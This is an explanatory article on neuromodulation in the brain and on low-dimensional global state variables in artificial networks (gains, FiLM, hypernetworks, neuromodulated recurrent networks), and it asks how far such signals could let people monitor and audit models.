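# Global state variables in neural networks, inspired by neuromodulation, and whether they make models easier to control

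## What is neuromodulation, and what is a global state variable in a neural network?

Neuromodulation is the process by which diffuse chemical signals, such as dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, change how neurons respond and learn. These chemicals affect how strongly a neuron reacts to its inputs, whether a connection can change, and how readily an animal gives up a familiar choice for an untried one. They carry little detail about the outside world themselves, but they change how neurons process that detail.

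Machine learning researchers have built artificial networks with a similar arrangement, in which a small set of numbers changes how the rest of the network computes. This appeals to people who supervise large models, because a model's behavior otherwise depends on billions of numbers that mean nothing individually. If a few numbers controlled the mode in which the model works, a person could perhaps read them, and even set them. Whether that is realistic depends on what the numbers do inside the network and what determines their values.

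### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network consists of units, which are simple functions loosely modeled on neurons. Rodriguez-Garcia, Mei and Ramaswamy (2024), in *Enhancing learning in spiking neural networks through neuronal heterogeneity and neuromodulatory signaling*, write the standard unit as

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights (one for each connection), b is a constant, and f is a fixed curve that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. The output y is the unit's activation. Engineers stack units in layers, so the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights.

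Training finds values for the weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, and an algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This process repeats many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. In most systems the weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every new input.

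Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer computes an update from a token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds it to that token's list. This running sum is called the residual stream. All later layers read from it, so a change to it can affect everything they compute.

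### How a neuromodulator differs from a fast transmitter

Most signaling between neurons is fast and point-to-point. When an impulse reaches the end of a nerve fiber, the fiber releases a transmitter such as glutamate, which crosses a gap of some tens of nanometers to receptors directly opposite. Those receptors are channels that open and let charge into the receiving cell. The whole process takes about one millisecond (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024, *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*) and involves only the two neurons on either side of the gap.

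Neuromodulators mostly travel by volume transmission. The chemical leaves the nerve fiber at points that don't face a partner cell, spreads through the fluid between cells, and acts on nearby cells that have a matching receptor. These receptors usually start a chain of reactions inside the cell rather than opening a channel themselves. The reactions can alter the cell's excitability, the strength of its synapses and even which genes it expresses. Relatively few neurons release neuromodulators. Avery and Krichmar (2017), in *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, count thousands of these neurons in a rodent and tens of thousands in a human, with fibers that run to broad areas of the nervous system.

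The two kinds of signal also differ in speed. In *An integrated modelling framework for neural circuits with multiple neuromodulators*, Joshi, Youssofzadeh and colleagues (2017) modeled three interacting modulator sources. They assumed that a population's firing rate settles in 10 to 100 milliseconds, while the modulators' effects take seconds to minutes. This gap was wide enough that they dropped the fast dynamics from their equations. It is also a reason to call a modulator's level a "state", because the level hardly changes during the fraction of a second in which a circuit does one piece of work, and so acts like a setting.

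The two kinds of chemical overlap somewhat. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) points out that serotonin and acetylcholine also act on some fast, channel-type receptors. The term "neuromodulator" therefore better describes how a chemical acts than which chemical it is.

### Doya's proposal

Kenji Doya, a Japanese computational neuroscientist, published the best-known attempt to explain what each modulator computes in 2002. He started from a practical problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Such programs have settings that an engineer must tune by hand. According to a text from ATR, a Japanese research institute, this is why most learning robots of the time worked only in laboratories, whereas very simple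 animals adjust to new surroundings without a supervisor. The diffuse modulator systems seemed like a possible mechanism for this tuning in animals.

A standard reinforcement learner keeps a running prediction V(t) of the reward still to come. After each step it computes an error and corrects the prediction:

δ(t) = r(t+1) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

V(t) ← V(t) + αδ(t)

Here r is the reward received. The learner then chooses action a, whose predicted value is Q(a), with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)).

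OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning* sets out Doya's mapping, which pairs four neuromodulators with four quantities in reinforcement learning. Dopamine signals δ, the reward prediction error, which is positive when things go better than expected and negative when an expected reward fails to arrive. Serotonin sets γ, the discount factor, which determines how far ahead a learner looks: roughly 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and roughly 100 when it is 0.99. Noradrenaline sets β, the inverse temperature, which controls how random choices are. Given two actions worth 1 and 0, a learner picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. Acetylcholine sets α, the learning rate. With α at 0.01, a learner averages over about its last 100 experiences.

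The proposal is attractive because it replaces vague words like "mood" and "arousal" with quantities that have known effects on behavior. It is still a hypothesis, and the evidence supports some of its four parts better than others.

The dopamine part, which predates Doya, has the most support. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in mice that used light to drive one class of neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region with dense dopamine input, in seven patterns, including steps and ramps. Dopamine release followed the time-difference calculation in the first equation above. It rose when the stimulation began, dipped when it ended, and stayed slightly below baseline while the stimulation was steady, as the equation predicts when γ is below 1. So the circuit seems to compute something very like δ. But dopamine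 neurons also respond to new or striking events that have no reward value, and Avery and Krichmar cite experiments in which animals depleted of dopamine performed worse but still learned.

There is decent evidence for serotonin too. OIST's chapter describes serotonin neurons that fire more while a rat waits for delayed food or water, and several laboratories found that activating such neurons with light makes animals more willing to wait. People whose diet temporarily lowers their serotonin tend to choose small immediate rewards. But Campbell and colleagues could estimate γ directly from how the dopamine circuit weighs recent against slightly older input (about 0.53 per second), which suggests that the circuit's wiring sets the time horizon. Serotonin could still adjust that weighting from outside the circuit, which their experiments did not test.

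The remaining two assignments are less settled. Later models have assigned the learning rate to serotonin or noradrenaline instead of acetylcholine. Theorists have linked short bursts of firing in noradrenaline neurons to sticking with the best option and steady firing to exploration, so a higher level of noradrenaline does not correspond to a fixed change in β. In a rival theory by Angela Yu and Peter Dayan, acetylcholine and noradrenaline both signal uncertainty. Acetylcholine signals the unreliability an animal already expects, and noradrenaline signals surprises that suggest the rules have changed.

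### Why the biology is messier than four dials

A neuromodulator's concentration is not enough to predict what a given circuit will do, partly because the effect depends on the circuit's receptors. In the striatum, dopamine excites cells that carry one receptor type (D1) and inhibits cells that carry another (D2). In the prefrontal cortex, slow background dopamine preferentially activates D1 and brief bursts activate D2, the reverse of the usual account of the striatum. The effect of D1 in the prefrontal cortex also follows an inverted U, with an optimum in the middle. *Neuromodulatory ascending systems* (Gambino, Bhik-Ghanie and colleagues, 2022) states that a modulator's influence depends on where its receptors are and how dense they are. Even circuits of the same kind can respond differently to the same modulator.

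The systems also act on one another, and Mei and colleagues list many such effects. Serotonin raises dopamine release through some receptors and lowers it through others, and it inhibits noradrenaline neurons. Noradrenaline and acetylcholine alter each other's release. Some neurons in the brain's main noradrenaline source also release dopamine into the hippocampus. Mei and colleagues conclude that several modulators typically take part in any one task, a "many-to-one" arrangement rather than one chemical per function. Changing one modulator in such a system would therefore change the others as well.

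The chemical also spreads unevenly. Özçete and colleagues report that about three quarters of the transmitter-containing swellings along dopamine fibers lack the protein machinery for rapid release. When dopamine is released, its concentration falls from hundreds of millimolar at the opening to nanomolar levels within micrometers and a few milliseconds. The recordings in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* suggest that different parts of the striatum receive specialized dopamine signals, rather than the single teaching signal of the traditional view. Researchers still disagree about how local release is. *Optical insights into spatial precision and release heterogeneity of neuromodulatory transmission* describes growing evidence that serotonin and oxytocin also act in small hotspots, which the older picture of slow, wide diffusion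 leaves out.

Engineers can still borrow the idea, but a variable named "serotonin" does whatever its design and training make it do. The name is not evidence that the variable works like the chemical, or that the chemical works as Doya suggested.

One principle that does carry over is that changing a few global quantities can alter what a fixed network does. Srikanth Ramaswamy, a neuroscientist who worked on a very detailed computer model of a piece of sensory cortex, gave an example in an interview with the podcast Brain Inspired. When his team first ran the model, it fired in synchronized bursts, much like an epileptic seizure. The model was based on data from brain slices bathed in more calcium than a living brain contains. The team imitated the lower natural level by making every synapse less likely to release its transmitter, and the activity became irregular and far more lifelike,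 with the wiring unchanged. Calcium is not a neuromodulator, but this result led Ramaswamy to study neuromodulation. *Informing deep neural networks by multiscale principles of neuromodulatory systems* (Mei, Muller and Ramaswamy, 2022) serves as the programme for bringing neuromodulation into deep learning. Its aim is "neuromodulation-aware" networks, though Ramaswamy acknowledged in the interview that no single account of modulator function fits every brain region and every chemical.

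### The general form

An ordinary trained network computes y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ stands for all the weights and y is the output. A network with a modulatory signal computes

y = f(x; θ, s)

s(t) = g(s(t−1), x(t))

The signal s is one or more numbers that change how other parts of the network compute or learn. The function g computes s from the current input and the previous value of s, so s can retain information from earlier steps. g can be a network (the modulating network), a hand-written rule, or a person who types in a value.

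A global state variable s is a modulatory signal that affects much of the network, can persist over time, and has few dimensions compared with the parameters θ. In a large model, θ has billions of entries, while s might have one, ten, or some hundreds. *Position Paper* (Li, Milling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template with the same split into a base network and a modulator network, and lists signals ranging from one gain per layer to a separate gate on each connection. One gain per layer is a global state variable if it persists, but a signal with a gate for each connection has as many entries as the weights, so it doesn't qualify, and nobody could monitor it. The framework is a conceptual draft without experiments.

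The signal s differs from an ordinary input in how it enters the network, although mathematically any function of x and s can treat the two as one longer x. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* contrasts the usual recurrent network, where an input can act only through a fixed set of input weights, with the brain, where synaptic strengths keep changing, partly under the influence of neuromodulators. (Recurrent networks feed their own activations back in at each step.) A modulatory signal multiplies, replaces or switches quantities that an ordinary input only adds to, which gives a few numbers more influence than they would have as extra entries in x.

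Designs differ most in what s acts on.

| What s acts on | Simple form | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | h becomes G(s) × h | Gain, the factor that multiplies a unit's input or output h |
| Weights | W becomes W + A(s) | The connections themselves. A hypernetwork outputs the weights of another network; an adapter is a small set of weights added to a frozen model |
| Learning | Δw = M(s) × (activity of the two connected units) | Plasticity, the capacity of connections to change with experience |
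| Output randomness | Probability of token i proportional to exp(z(i) / T(s)) | Temperature T, which divides the logits z (the scores of the possible next tokens); a higher T gives more random text |
| Choice of sub-network | y = sum of R(k) × E(k), with most R(k) at zero | Which sub-networks, or experts, E(k) process a token; a router computes the factors R(k) |

These categories overlap more than the table suggests, and they mainly record which part of the network the designer chose to adjust. Doubling a unit's output has the same effect on the next layer as doubling all the weights that lead out of it, so a gain is a very restricted change of weights. Setting the gain to zero for a whole group of units is equivalent to removing a sub-network. Temperature is a gain of 1/T on the logits.

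If s opens a gate on learning, the weights change while the gate is open and stay changed after it closes, whereas the effect of s on a gain disappears when s returns to its old value. The formula in the table is a three-factor rule, in which learning depends on M as well as on the activity of the two connected units. When M is zero, nothing is learned. Someone supervising such a network therefore needs the history of s, as well as its present value, to know how the network came to behave as it does.

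### Four properties to compare

Four properties make it possible to compare designs that otherwise have little in common.

The number of dimensions is how many numbers s contains. It sets a rough limit on how much a person has to monitor. The limit is only rough because a single number with many decimal places can in principle encode a lot of information, and nothing inherent in training pushes the network to use that number in the simple way its designer intended.

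Reach is how much of the network the signal affects. The calcium correction in the cortex model affected every synapse. Sampling temperature directly affects only the last step of a language model, after all the layers have run, but it also influences later steps because the chosen token becomes part of the next input.

Speed is how often s changes, which can be once per training run, once per task, at every token, or at every layer within a token. A person can follow a value that changes once per conversation, but needs software to monitor one that changes at every token. However, a slow variable may still reflect the previous situation after a new one has begun.

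The last property is whether a person can say what the signal means. Doya's γ is easy to interpret because anyone who knows the equation can predict that raising it makes a learner more patient. Many learned signals can't be interpreted this way. A variable labeled "caution" has that meaning only to the extent that raising it makes the model more cautious across many situations and does little else, which needs to be tested.

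### Explicit and implicit state

An explicit state is a state variable built into the design at a known place, where someone can read and set it. An implicit state is a state-like quantity that training produced and that researchers must find in the activations. OIST's chapter describes a 2018 example in which Jane Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on choice tasks with changing reward probabilities and then froze its weights. The network still adapted to new probabilities because its activations had come to represent them and updated with each outcome, although nobody had designed a variable for that purpose.

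Researchers have two basic tools for studying implicit states, probes and steering. A probe is a simple function, often just a weighted sum, that reads a quantity from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to change its behavior, for instance by adding a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. It shows that a change at that place alters the output, though the change may also put the model in conditions it would never reach on its own.

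Oversight means watching and correcting a system while it is in use. An audit examines the system against stated criteria. If a model had an explicit caution variable between 0 and 1, an overseer would monitor the value while the model worked, and would raise it or stop the model if it fell too low for the task. An auditor would first set a criterion, such as that the model must ask for confirmation before deleting any file when caution is set to 0.9, and would then run enough cases to find out whether the model meets it.

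## How can one signal change the strength of many units at once?

A caution variable like the one just described would have to act on thousands of units at once. The simplest way is to let the variable set each unit's gain without changing the weights.

### Gain and shift

The table shows three units with inputs of 2, 1 and 0.5. Each unit outputs max(0, gain × input − 1), so its output is 0 until gain × input exceeds the threshold of 1. The last row keeps the gain at 1 and instead adds 3 to every input.

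| Setting | Unit with input 2 | Unit with input 1 | Unit with input 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gain 1, shift +3 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

Raising the gain from 1 to 3 activates all three units instead of one, although the inputs and weights haven't changed. Changing one number therefore changes which units send signals to later layers. This depends on applying the threshold after the gain. If the gain multiplied the outputs instead, a gain of 3 would give 3, 0 and 0, leaving two units inactive.

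The additive shift also activates all three units, but it raises their inputs by the same amount, while a gain of 3 triples the differences between them. A unit with an input of zero stays silent at any gain, but a large enough shift will activate it. *GAIN* (2026), which describes a way to adapt trained models to new domains by scaling, links this to the neuroscience finding that scaling a neuron's output changes how strongly it responds but not which stimuli it responds to, whereas adding to the output changes its selectivity.

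*Feature-wise transformations* (2018) shows why adding an input to a layer can't directly change a unit's gain. When a state variable z is appended to a layer's input x, the layer computes Wx + Vz, where V holds the weights for z. Vz doesn't depend on x, so it only shifts the result. Later layers can turn that shift into something more complicated, but for z to scale units directly, the designer has to build in a multiplication.

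### Feature-wise modulation

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, combined the two operations in a layer that engineers can insert almost anywhere in a network. The name stands for Feature-wise Linear Modulation:

FiLM(F) = γF + β

F is one feature of the network, γ is its gain and β is its shift. In an image network, a feature is the map of outputs produced by applying one detector at every position in the image, so a single γ scales that detector's output everywhere. A separate network, the FiLM generator, computes γ and β from another source of information. It works like a small hypernetwork that outputs only gains and shifts.

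The test used computer-generated pictures of simple solids, with questions such as whether there are fewer tiny yellow cylinders than yellow metal cubes. A recurrent network processed the question and set a gain and a shift for each of 128 feature maps in each of the image network's four blocks, 1,024 numbers in all. The image network received no other information about the question. The system answered 97.7% of questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 95.5% for the best earlier model trained without extra supervision. Accuracy on the validation set was 97.3% when only one of the four blocks was modulated and 21.4% when none were.

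The trained gains ranged from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at zero, so the generator was switching many feature maps off. About 36% of the gains were negative, which inverts a map. When Perez and colleagues replaced every gain with its average over the training data, accuracy fell by 65.4 percentage points. Doing the same to the shifts lowered it by 1.0 point. The task doesn't require gains, though, because a network trained with shifts alone was only 1.5 points less accurate. The large drop shows that this particular network had come to rely on its gains. Another network with the same accuracy could carry the same information in a different way, and an auditor who looked only at its gains would miss it.

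A set of 1,024 numbers that changes with every question is hardly a global state variable, but it has some structure that people can use. The team found that they could build the settings for a question about cyan cubes, a combination missing from the training data, by taking the settings for cyan spheres, adding those for brown cubes and subtracting those for brown spheres. This arithmetic applied to about a third of the questions in one test and raised accuracy on those from 71.5% to 80.7%. However, *Feature-wise transformations* plotted the same model's settings and found that they form clear groups for some feature maps, separating questions about objects in front from those about objects behind, for instance, and are hard to interpret for others. It concludes that networks have no single way of using FiLM.

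Current image and audio generators use a close relative of FiLM. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, and they need to know at each step how much noise remains. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) compared several ways to supply such information to a transformer. The best was to compute gains and shifts from it, which beat both adding extra tokens and letting the model attend to the information separately. As *AnyPhoto* (2026) describes, the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine the timestep and the text prompt into one global vector, from which each block gets three sets of numbers:

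x becomes x + c × F((1 + a) × norm(x) + b)

Here norm(x) is the block's input brought to a standard scale, F is the block's main computation, a is a scaling factor, b is a shift, and c sets how much the block contributes to the running result.

The timestep is close to a global state variable because it is a single number, has a clear meaning, and affects every block. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) shares more across blocks, using one set of modulation values for all of them plus a fixed offset for each. Its gains depend on the timestep and the clip's duration. The duration also reaches each block through a side channel, a route by which information affects the output without passing through the explicit state. In this case, the side channel is a second path alongside the text prompt. Changing the duration only in the modulation signal would therefore give the model two conflicting durations.

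Results in robotics are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that robots with several cameras struggled to follow spoken-style instructions because of misleading correlations in the images, and it uses FiLM to make the visual features depend on the instruction. Using a separate gain for each image patch led to poor instruction following, so the final design gives each hidden unit one gain that applies across all patches. In *JEPA Dots* (2026), adding FiLM to a robot model raised the success rate from 83.8% to 84.9% in a first comparison. Over three independent runs, the complete model and its counterpart without FiLM both averaged 81.9%, though some individual tasks improved with FiLM.

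### One signal shared by every unit

Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours*, reduced the signal to a short list z that every neuron in the main network receives. A neuron with input x produces

output = σ(zᵀ(x w + v))

where σ is the activation function, and w and v are fixed lists of numbers belonging to that neuron. If z is a single number, the neuron's gain is zw and its shift is zv. The neurons therefore respond differently to the same z, much as cells with different receptors respond differently to dopamine. A recurrent modulating network computes z from past actions and rewards, while the main network sees only the current observation.

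The tests used reinforcement learning problems in which some fact about the surroundings is hidden and changes between episodes. In the simplest, the agent sees a target's position with an unknown error. At the start of an episode, z barely depended on the error. As rewards came in, z settled at a value that depended smoothly on the error. The agent earned 4,534 points on average, close to the theoretical best of 4,679. In a second problem, a steady wind pushed the agent off course, and z varied with the wind's direction but not with the target's location, which the agent could see. On average, the modulated networks learned faster than ordinary recurrent networks of nearly the same size and ended with better policies.

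The third problem had two targets, one with a reward and one with a penalty. Here z seemed to reflect the agent's own situation as well as the task, and Vecoven and colleagues found it harder to interpret. All three problems used the same architecture. The training objective rewarded good actions and included nothing to keep z simple, so z was readable in the easier problems as a by-product of training.

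An even simpler signal is a single constant. In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues multiplied all of a network's recurrent weights by the same factor. They trained networks to respond to a stimulus one way with the weights at full strength and another way with them halved, and the networks learned both behaviors with one set of weights. By scaling nine separate groups of neurons, each a tenth of the network, they got nine different behaviors. Although the change to the weights was simple, its effects on the activity of individual neurons were hard to predict.

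They also trained 29 networks to switch behavior at a factor of 9 and then tried the values in between. Every network moved gradually from one behavior to the other, but the factor that produced half the effect ranged from 2.1 to 6.5, so at a factor of 4 some networks were past the halfway point and others had not reached it. A setting that was safe in one network would therefore have to be tested again in the next, even though the factor had the same range in both.

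One scalar can also compensate for damage to a network's weights. In *Learned adaptive properties for mitigation of weight perturbations in embedded spiking networks*, each neuron learns its own way to adjust its firing threshold, or how quickly its activity fades, in response to a global signal. This restored high accuracy in recurrent networks after a wide range of disturbances to the weights, but it didn't work in feedforward networks, where activity passes through only once.

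### A slow network that sets three signals

The clearest small example of a readable signal comes from *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, a 2024 paper by Julia Costacurta and three colleagues at Stanford University. Their design, the neuromodulated recurrent network, joins a small, slow network to a larger, faster one that produces the output. The small network has M units with state z and the large one has N units with state x. Both receive the input u:

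τ_z dz/dt = −z + W_z φ(z) + B_z u

s = sigmoid(Az + b)

W(s) = s₁ℓ₁r₁ᵀ + s₂ℓ₂r₂ᵀ + … + s_Kℓ_Kr_Kᵀ

τ_x dx/dt = −x + W(s) φ(x) + B_x u

The function φ is a fixed S-shaped curve, and the output is a weighted sum of x plus a constant. The time constants τ_z and τ_x set how quickly each network changes. In the main experiments they were 100 and 10, so the modulating network was ten times slower. The sigmoid maps each of the K signals to a value between 0 and 1.

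The signals act in the third line. Each product ℓ_k r_kᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which takes one weighted sum of the network's activity, with weights r_k, and feeds the result back to all units in the fixed proportions ℓ_k. With N = 100, the full weight matrix has 10,000 entries, but if K = 3 it consists of three such feedback loops, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ each scale the strength of one loop.

A simplified case shows what the volume controls do. Suppose that φ does nothing, that there is no input, that ℓ_k equals r_k, and that the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Let w_k be the amount of pattern k in the network's current activity. The equation for x then splits into K separate ones:

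τ_x dw_k/dt = −w_k + s_k w_k = −(1 − s_k) w_k

So w_k decays exponentially with a time constant of τ_x / (1 − s_k). With τ_x at 10, the time constant is 10 when s_k is 0, 100 when s_k is 0.9 and 1,000 when s_k is 0.99. The signal therefore controls how long the network retains each pattern. The full network is nonlinear and its patterns may not be orthogonal, so these time constants are only a guide to its behavior.

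Engineers had reached nearly the same equation by another route. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design from 1997, keeps a list of stored values c and updates it at each step:

LSTM: c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × (new content)

Modulated network: w(t) = s(t) × w(t−1) + (input)

An LSTM's forget gate f has a value between 0 and 1 for each stored value. It sets how much of the stored value the network keeps at each step, exactly as s does in the simplified network. Costacurta and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce the dynamics of their network. Their design's appeal to an overseer is therefore that it has few gates, whereas an LSTM has a forget gate for every stored value.

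#### The interval-timing test

In the main experiment, a network receives three cues: measure, wait and go. It has to measure the time between the first two and, after the go cue, produce an output that rises in a straight line for the same length of time. The team trained the network on four intervals, then tested it on shorter and longer ones. They compared their network (N = 100, M = 5, K = 3) with three others of about the same number of parameters, which were an unmodulated network with the same rank-three weights (N = 106), an ordinary recurrent network (N = 31) and an LSTM (N = 15). They trained ten of each from different random starting points.

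The modulated network, the ordinary network and the LSTM all learned the four training intervals accurately. The modulated network consistently had the lowest error on the new intervals. The plotted example of the unmodulated rank-three network failed on both the shorter and the longer intervals.

For a stripped-down version with a single signal and a linear output network, they could calculate in advance what the signal had to be. If the target output is f(t) and the readout's constant is d, then approximately

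s(t) = (1 / ℓᵀr) × (1 + τ_x f′(t) / (f(t) − d))

where f′ is the rate at which the output changes. The trained network's signal matched this closely, for both familiar and new intervals. It's rare to have a formula for what an internal variable should be, and it makes the signal readable in a strong sense: the output determines the signal, and a person can check one against the other.

With three signals there was no such formula, so the team plotted them. Each varied with the stage of the task. Between the wait and go cues, s₁ took different values for short and long intervals, which prepared the network to produce the right ramp. During the ramp, s₃ reached its limit earlier for shorter intervals and seemed to help end the output. The team then disabled one signal at a time by holding it near its initial value while the others varied freely. This hurt performance every time, most of all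 for s₁ and s₃. Holding s₃ stopped the network from adjusting the slope of the ramp properly.

Holding s₃ fixed showed that the network needs it to set the slope of the ramp. Its timing suggests only a stop signal, so the label "end of ramp" would have been reasonable but incomplete. Intervening on a signal can reveal functions that observation alone misses.

#### Other tasks

The same design can switch between tasks. Costacurta and colleagues trained it on three variants of a task in which the network receives an angle and must output either that angle or its opposite, sometimes from memory. They then froze the output network and retrained only the modulating network on a fourth variant. The retrained model matched the LSTM and the ordinary recurrent network, and did considerably better than the unmodulated rank-three network. Only the modulating network received the task identity, so this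 information could affect the output only through three numbers. Task identity therefore had no side channel of the kind found in *Stable Audio 3*.

In a harder memory test, the network received a position q followed by 25 integers and had to output the integer at position q. Modulated networks and LSTMs succeeded, while the ungated networks largely failed. In the example that the team examined, some signals flipped between 0 and 1 at about the time the requested integer arrived, and others went to zero. The signals were still interpretable, but the reduction from units to signals was much smaller, with eight signals for only 18 output units. This network also had an extra connection from the output network back to the modulating one.

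Two designs from 2026 restrict the signal in ways that would make it easier to monitor. In *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation*, the slow network sets the scaling of the fast network's weights at the start of each trial, based on the previous trial's outcome, and then holds it constant, so a person would have one setting per trial to inspect. *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware* describes a brain-inspired chip setup with three shared gains, which a small modulating network updates every 40 milliseconds. The system keeps each gain between 1/1.3 and 1.3 times its calibrated value, whatever the modulating network learns.

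#### Why the small size matters

The three signals in the timing network are easy to interpret partly because there are so few of them and partly because the task is so simple. A researcher can plot all three for every interval on one page, and can test all eight combinations of holding each signal fixed or leaving it free. With 30 signals, there would be more than a billion combinations. The task also has essentially one hidden quantity, the length of the interval, so three signals are more than enough to represent it clearly.

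A language model has to track far more than one quantity. A designer would have to add signals, which makes monitoring harder, or let each signal carry several meanings, as z seems to have done in the two-target problem. Costacurta and colleagues list scale as a limitation, since their largest networks had about 100 neurons and related work uses thousands. Their result shows that a learned signal can be both useful and readable, but it gives little reason to expect that a signal will stay readable in a network a million times larger.

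### One gate per neuron

Some designs inspired by neuromodulation have no low-dimensional signal. Goto, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromodulation—inspired gated associative memory networks*, studied networks that store patterns in their connections and recover a whole pattern from a partial cue. In their settings, such a network can store about 0.13 patterns per neuron, or 130 patterns in a network of 1,000 neurons. Beyond that limit, its state typically comes close to the right pattern, lingers and then drifts away.

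They gave each neuron i a gate:

dx_i/dt = σ(z_i) × (−x_i + input from the other neurons)

The gate multiplies the neuron's entire rate of change. A partly closed gate slows the neuron without changing where it settles, and a fully closed gate freezes it. The network's own activity controls the gates through random connections. In simulations with on-off gates, the network stopped near the stored pattern and stayed there, even well past the usual capacity limit, with no change to the stored connections. Gates that closed only partly made the memory last longer.

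The closer the cue is to the stored pattern, the closer such a network's final state will be. The network therefore doesn't always complete the pattern, and part of what looks like extra memory is the cue persisting in the network's state. More important for oversight, a network of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 gates. Although neuromodulation inspired the mechanism, it doesn't provide a small set of numbers that someone could read.

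### Four signals with chemical names

At the opposite extreme, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, used four signals and named them dopamine, serotonin, norepinephrine (another name for noradrenaline) and acetylcholine. They state that the labels "carry no physiological meaning". The equations bear this out. For each neuron, the network first combines three of the signals into one number:

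p = R₁ × dopamine + R₂ × serotonin + R₃ × norepinephrine

The R's are the neuron's sensitivities. The same p raises or lowers the neuron's gain, shifts its input and sets a gate on its output, so nobody can adjust these three effects independently. The effect of "dopamine" on a neuron depends entirely on that neuron's R₁. "Acetylcholine" has an unrelated effect. It leaves the network's final answer unchanged at 1 and inverts it at 0.

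The networks had about ten hidden neurons and had to compute five logical functions of two inputs, including AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one input is true). An evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best candidates, found the connections and the sensitivities. The team chose the signal values by hand, setting the first three to 0.10, 0.90 and 0.10 for AND.

With modulation alone and the same standard activation function for every task, no run mastered all five tasks, because accuracy on XOR stalled at 75%. When the activation function also switched to a sine wave for XOR, all 30 runs succeeded, typically within 14 generations. All 30 failed when the switch remained but the modulatory signals were identical for every task. Ordinary gradient training solved all five tasks with the standard activation function in a network of the same design, so the failure with modulation alone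 came from the search method.

Claret and colleagues also tested the gain, the shift and the gate separately. With two inputs, any one of them was enough. With three, shifts alone succeeded in every run and gains alone in 63%. In the trained FiLM network, by contrast, the gains carried nearly all the information. Whether gains or shifts matter more seems to depend on the task and on how the network was trained, so an auditor can't assume the answer in advance.

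The signals in this network are easy to read because people set them by hand. The network cannot identify which task it faces, so someone has to supply the right signal values and activation function each time. Whether the values work also depends on the rest of the design. When the team tried ten random sets of signal values, keeping the inversion setting correct, only one set reached full success.

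## How can a small code generate the weights of a larger network?

To respond to a different pattern, a unit must have new weights, not just a new gain. Even a small network has too many weights for a person to set by hand, but a hypernetwork can generate them for a main network from a short list of numbers, called the code.

Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, put the idea into its modern form. They credit Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested in the early 1990s that one network could produce context-dependent weight changes in another. In their simplest version, each layer j has a code z_j, which the hypernetwork g turns into that layer's weights:

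W_j = g(z_j)

Training adjusts the hypernetwork g and the codes together. In a test on handwritten digits, a code of four numbers generated the 12,544 weights of one layer. The network classified 99.24% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.28% when the weights were trained the usual way. But most of the information is in the hypernetwork, which had 4,240 parameters. The code is also fixed after training, so it compresses the weights but doesn't act as a state.

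In the recurrent version the code does change. At every step, a small recurrent network receives the current input and the main network's previous activations, and outputs a code of N numbers. The main network's weights are then

W(z) = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_N W_N

where each W_k is a full-sized matrix that training has fixed. For a main network of 1,000 units and a 64-number code, that means 64 matrices of a million entries each. Ha and colleagues found that this used too much memory for real problems. They kept a single matrix and let the code scale its rows:

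row i of W(z) = d_i(z) × row i of W

Row i holds the weights that lead into unit i, so this multiplies the unit's summed input by d_i, which is a gain. The code also sets a constant for each unit. In practice, then, the first weight generator for recurrent networks came down to a gain and a shift per unit, the same two operations as in FiLM. (The neuromodulated recurrent network lies in between, since its sum of rank-one matrices is cheap to store.)

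### One code per task

A network that learns several tasks in sequence tends to overwrite the earlier ones. von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019), in *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, gave each task its own learned code, from which a hypernetwork generates all the weights of the network that performs the task. When they train on task T, they add a penalty to the loss:

loss = (error on task T) + β/(T − 1) × Σ ‖weights from code t now − weights from code t before‖²

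The sum is over the earlier tasks, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs only the codes for those tasks and a copy of the hypernetwork from before the new training began, not data from the tasks.

The hypernetwork was tested on 100 versions of the digit task, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. At the end, it performed almost as well on the early tasks as on the late ones. Two other methods gradually lost accuracy on earlier tasks, and a third retained what it had learned but never reached high accuracy.

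The penalty would also help an auditor. A code's effect depends entirely on the hypernetwork, so retraining the hypernetwork can change what an approved code does, and inspecting the code wouldn't reveal the change. Penalizing changes in the generated weights keeps old codes close to their tested behavior. The penalty is only a soft constraint on weights, so someone would still have to repeat the behavioral tests.

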